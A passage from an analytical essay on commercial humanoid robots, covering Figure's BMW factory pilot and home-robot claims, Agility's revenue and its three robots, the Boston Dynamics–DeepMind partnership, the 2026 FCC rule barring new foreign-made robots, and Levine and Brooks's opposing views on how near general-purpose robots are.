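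Figure did then get its robots into production. Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy* cites BMW's account of a ten-month pilot in which the robots positioned sheet metal for more than 30,000 vehicles. They loaded a few parts for each vehicle, and other machines did the welding. Figure reported in November 2025 that the robots had run for about 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, an average of one every 50 seconds.

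This is useful work, and much better evidence than a film. It is also close to the easiest kind of job for a humanoid, because the same parts arrive in the same place all day, and a fixed arm can already do much of it. The case for a humanoid is that the factory could move it to another job next month, and ten months on the same job don't show whether that would work.

Less evidence supports Figure's claims about its home robot. When the company presented its third-generation model, Figure 03, it promised that the robot would wash dishes and clean without human guidance. The Decoder's *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes* quotes Adcock's assurance that "nothing in this film is teleoperated". Like DeepMind's similar label, that rules out an operator but not repeated takes, and it doesn't establish that anyone has the robot at home.

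In spring 2026 Figure announced that its factory had delivered more than 350 of the new robots and had gone from making one a day to one an hour. The delivery figure counts robots that left the factory, not sales. The company calls the faster rate a 24-fold improvement, which is correct only if the factory runs around the clock. With a single eight-hour shift, the increase would be eightfold. Like Tesla, Figure says that a larger fleet will supply data for training its AI.

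So Ulanoff was right to doubt Figure's promises about homes, but he could have given it more credit for its factory work at BMW, which followed the company's claim within about a year.

### Agility's three robots

Agility Robotics has sold humanoids for commercial work for longer than almost any other company, and investors have been able to see its accounts since it went public in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies reports that Agility had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026, with no robot sales. Customers had committed nine facilities, but the flagship customer had three robots, and customers had confirmed only one deployment.

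Agility's robot, Digit, mostly carries plastic storage totes between shelves and conveyors. In November 2025, the company announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, where commercial work began in June 2024. Over about 17 months of five-day weeks, that comes to roughly 270 totes a day. A person moving one every 30 seconds would move that many in a little over two hours. The average gives some idea of the scale, but it is a poor guide to the robots' current speed because they may have worked much faster towards the end.

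Agility's revenue looks better per robot. If three robots earned all of it, each brought in about $9,700 a month, which would be a good price for warehouse labour. Investors valued the company at $2.5 billion in the hope that it can place many more robots. Its biggest order, for 1,000 robots to ship in 2027, is worth $300 million, but it comes from a related party (a business with ties to Agility), so it is weaker evidence of demand than an order from an unrelated buyer would be.

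Apollo 2's work for Mercedes-Benz is similar to these deployments. In all of them, a humanoid repeats one kind of handling job in a place organised around machines, rather than switching between many unfamiliar tasks. A small number of buyers have started to pay for this work.

### Boston Dynamics and DeepMind

Boston Dynamics (2026) announced on 5 January that it would work with DeepMind to combine Gemini Robotics models with its new Atlas humanoid, starting with jobs in the car industry. Hyundai owns most of Boston Dynamics, so the partners already have a customer with many factories.

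The partnership suits both companies. Boston Dynamics spent decades making robots that run, jump and recover from a shove, but it was only in 2024, once AI had made robots much quicker to train, that it decided to build a commercial humanoid. DeepMind has AI models but no humanoid of its own. Alberto Rodriguez, who directs Atlas's behaviour, said that his team needed a partner to develop "new kinds of visual-language-action models for these complex robots".

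The companies announced joint research, which is a different kind of promise from a delivery date. DeepMind's July release doesn't show how far that research had progressed. The planner directed Boston Dynamics' Spot, while the published success rates for whole-body work came from Apollo 2. The natural result to look for next would be Atlas's success rates on a Hyundai production line, with the number of attempts.

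### The US ban on new foreign-made robots

Google makes robot software and depends on other companies for the bodies. The Next Web wrote that many of the bodies Google's software might run on come from China, and that the United States had "just moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots". This is a reasonable concern for Google, but the rule is broader than that description in one way and narrower in another.

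On 28 July, two days before the Gemini release, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced mobile robots to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers a security risk. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and new models on the list can't get it (FCC, 2026). The security agencies behind the decision worried that foreign governments could use robots to spy on Americans or take control of the machines remotely.

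The rule applies to new humanoid models built in any foreign country, including Germany and Japan, but China has the most to lose. Barclays estimates that China accounted for about 85% of the world's humanoid deployments in 2025. The rule doesn't affect robots that people already own, so a laboratory with a Unitree G1, the robot in the *CLIFT* paper, can keep using it. Shops can also keep selling models that the FCC authorised before 28 July.

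The ban can also apply to an American company's robots. According to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, a robot counts as domestic only if the manufacturer makes it in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components. That threshold rises to 75% for robots delivered from 2029. A robot with $40,000 worth of parts could therefore contain just under $14,000 of foreign parts now, and just under $10,000 from 2029.

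Hands could use up much of that allowance. Apollo 2 is an American robot, but in the July demonstrations it used hands from Beijing-based Inspire and Singapore-based Sharpa. If Apptronik sold a new model with imported hands, their cost would count as foreign content. However, Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that the parts test doesn't apply to commercially available off-the-shelf products, so a humanoid that anybody can order might only have to be made in the United States. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) explains that a robot that passes the test isn't covered and needs no special permission.

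For Google's software, the consequences depend on the body:

- Atlas, Spot and Apollo come from American companies, so they are the safest choices for the US market, provided that new models pass the test.
- Fixed industrial arms fall outside the rule. That should protect two-armed systems like the Franka Duo when they are bolted down, though Morrison Foerster warns that a "fixed" robot which people can move around may be a harder case.
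- New Chinese humanoids are effectively shut out of the United States. Their makers can apply to the Department of War for an exemption, but the firm considers approval highly unlikely for a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers.
- Chinese models that already have authorisation can stay on sale, but what software their makers may add is less clear. The FCC allows updates until at least 2029 if they "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers". A security patch obviously qualifies. Replacing the robot's AI with Gemini might not.

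This rule doesn't stop Google from supplying its models for Chinese robots in other countries. But it weakens Hassabis's plan for an Android for robots, because Android spread on cheap phones from many manufacturers, and the cheapest humanoids are Chinese. It also gives Tesla, Figure and 1X some protection from low-priced competitors at home, as Morningstar analyst Kangyuxiao Li points out in the Associated Press story. Li doesn't expect the ban to slow China's development much.

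In October the FCC gave the chipmaker Intel a one-year waiver from the rule to avoid disruptions, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* calls it the first waiver for robotics.

### How near is a general-purpose robot?

Researchers disagree about this at least as much as journalists do. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, makes one of the best cases for optimism. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his median estimate for a robot that could run a household by itself was about five years, or around 2030.

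Levine argues that robots can start to improve quickly before they are finished. Once a robot is good enough at some job for people to want it, it collects data while it works, and the people around it correct its mistakes. Better data makes it useful for more jobs, which puts more robots to work. He thinks household robots have an advantage over self-driving cars because a robot that drops a shirt can pick it up and learn from the error, while a car may not be able to recover from its mistake.

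His company, Physical Intelligence, has some evidence that skills transfer to new places. In April 2025 it tested a model called π0.5 by having it tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. The model did better in new homes as the team added training environments, and with about 100 it did nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes themselves. A general-purpose robot needs this ability, but the robot in these tests had wheels and simple grippers and made plenty of mistakes.

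Rodney Brooks, who dismissed the Beijing race as a stunt, argues in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are collecting the wrong data. Videos of people doing chores show where their hands go but not what they feel through the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in each hand. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman lit a match easily, then took about four times as long after researchers numbed her fingertips, even though her sight, muscles and knowledge of matches hadn't changed.

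He also considers full-size walking robots too dangerous to stand near, and advises people to keep three metres away. A humanoid scaled up to twice the height has eight times the mass and falls twice as far, so it hits the floor, or a child, with sixteen times the energy. A small robot falling safely in a laboratory is therefore little evidence that a large one would be safe in a kitchen.

Levine and Brooks both have commercial interests. Levine's company sells the approach he is optimistic about, and Brooks co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots. Their evidence still deserves more weight than a production target because other researchers can test it.

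Events since then have supported both Levine and Brooks. General-purpose AI models now beat specially trained ones on many robotics benchmarks, and DeepMind's November model improved greatly on tasks its baseline could hardly do. This fits Levine's expectation of fast progress. But Tesla's engineers still name the hand among their hardest problems, 1X has added touch sensors to NEO's fingers, and in July DeepMind's Kanishka Rao called true dexterity a distant goal. Brooks seems right that hands are the bottleneck, but it may not last as long as he expects, since companies can add sensors and collect touch data once they decide they need to.

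Levine's cycle also needs customers who keep using their robots because the robots are useful. So far, Tesla plans to pay for its robots' practice, 1X is paying operators to do what its robots can't yet do, and Agility had three robots at its main customer. It seems likely that a humanoid will do several factory jobs reliably by 2030. One that can walk into a stranger's house and do whatever it is asked is possible by then, but robot hands would have to improve much faster than they have in the past two years.
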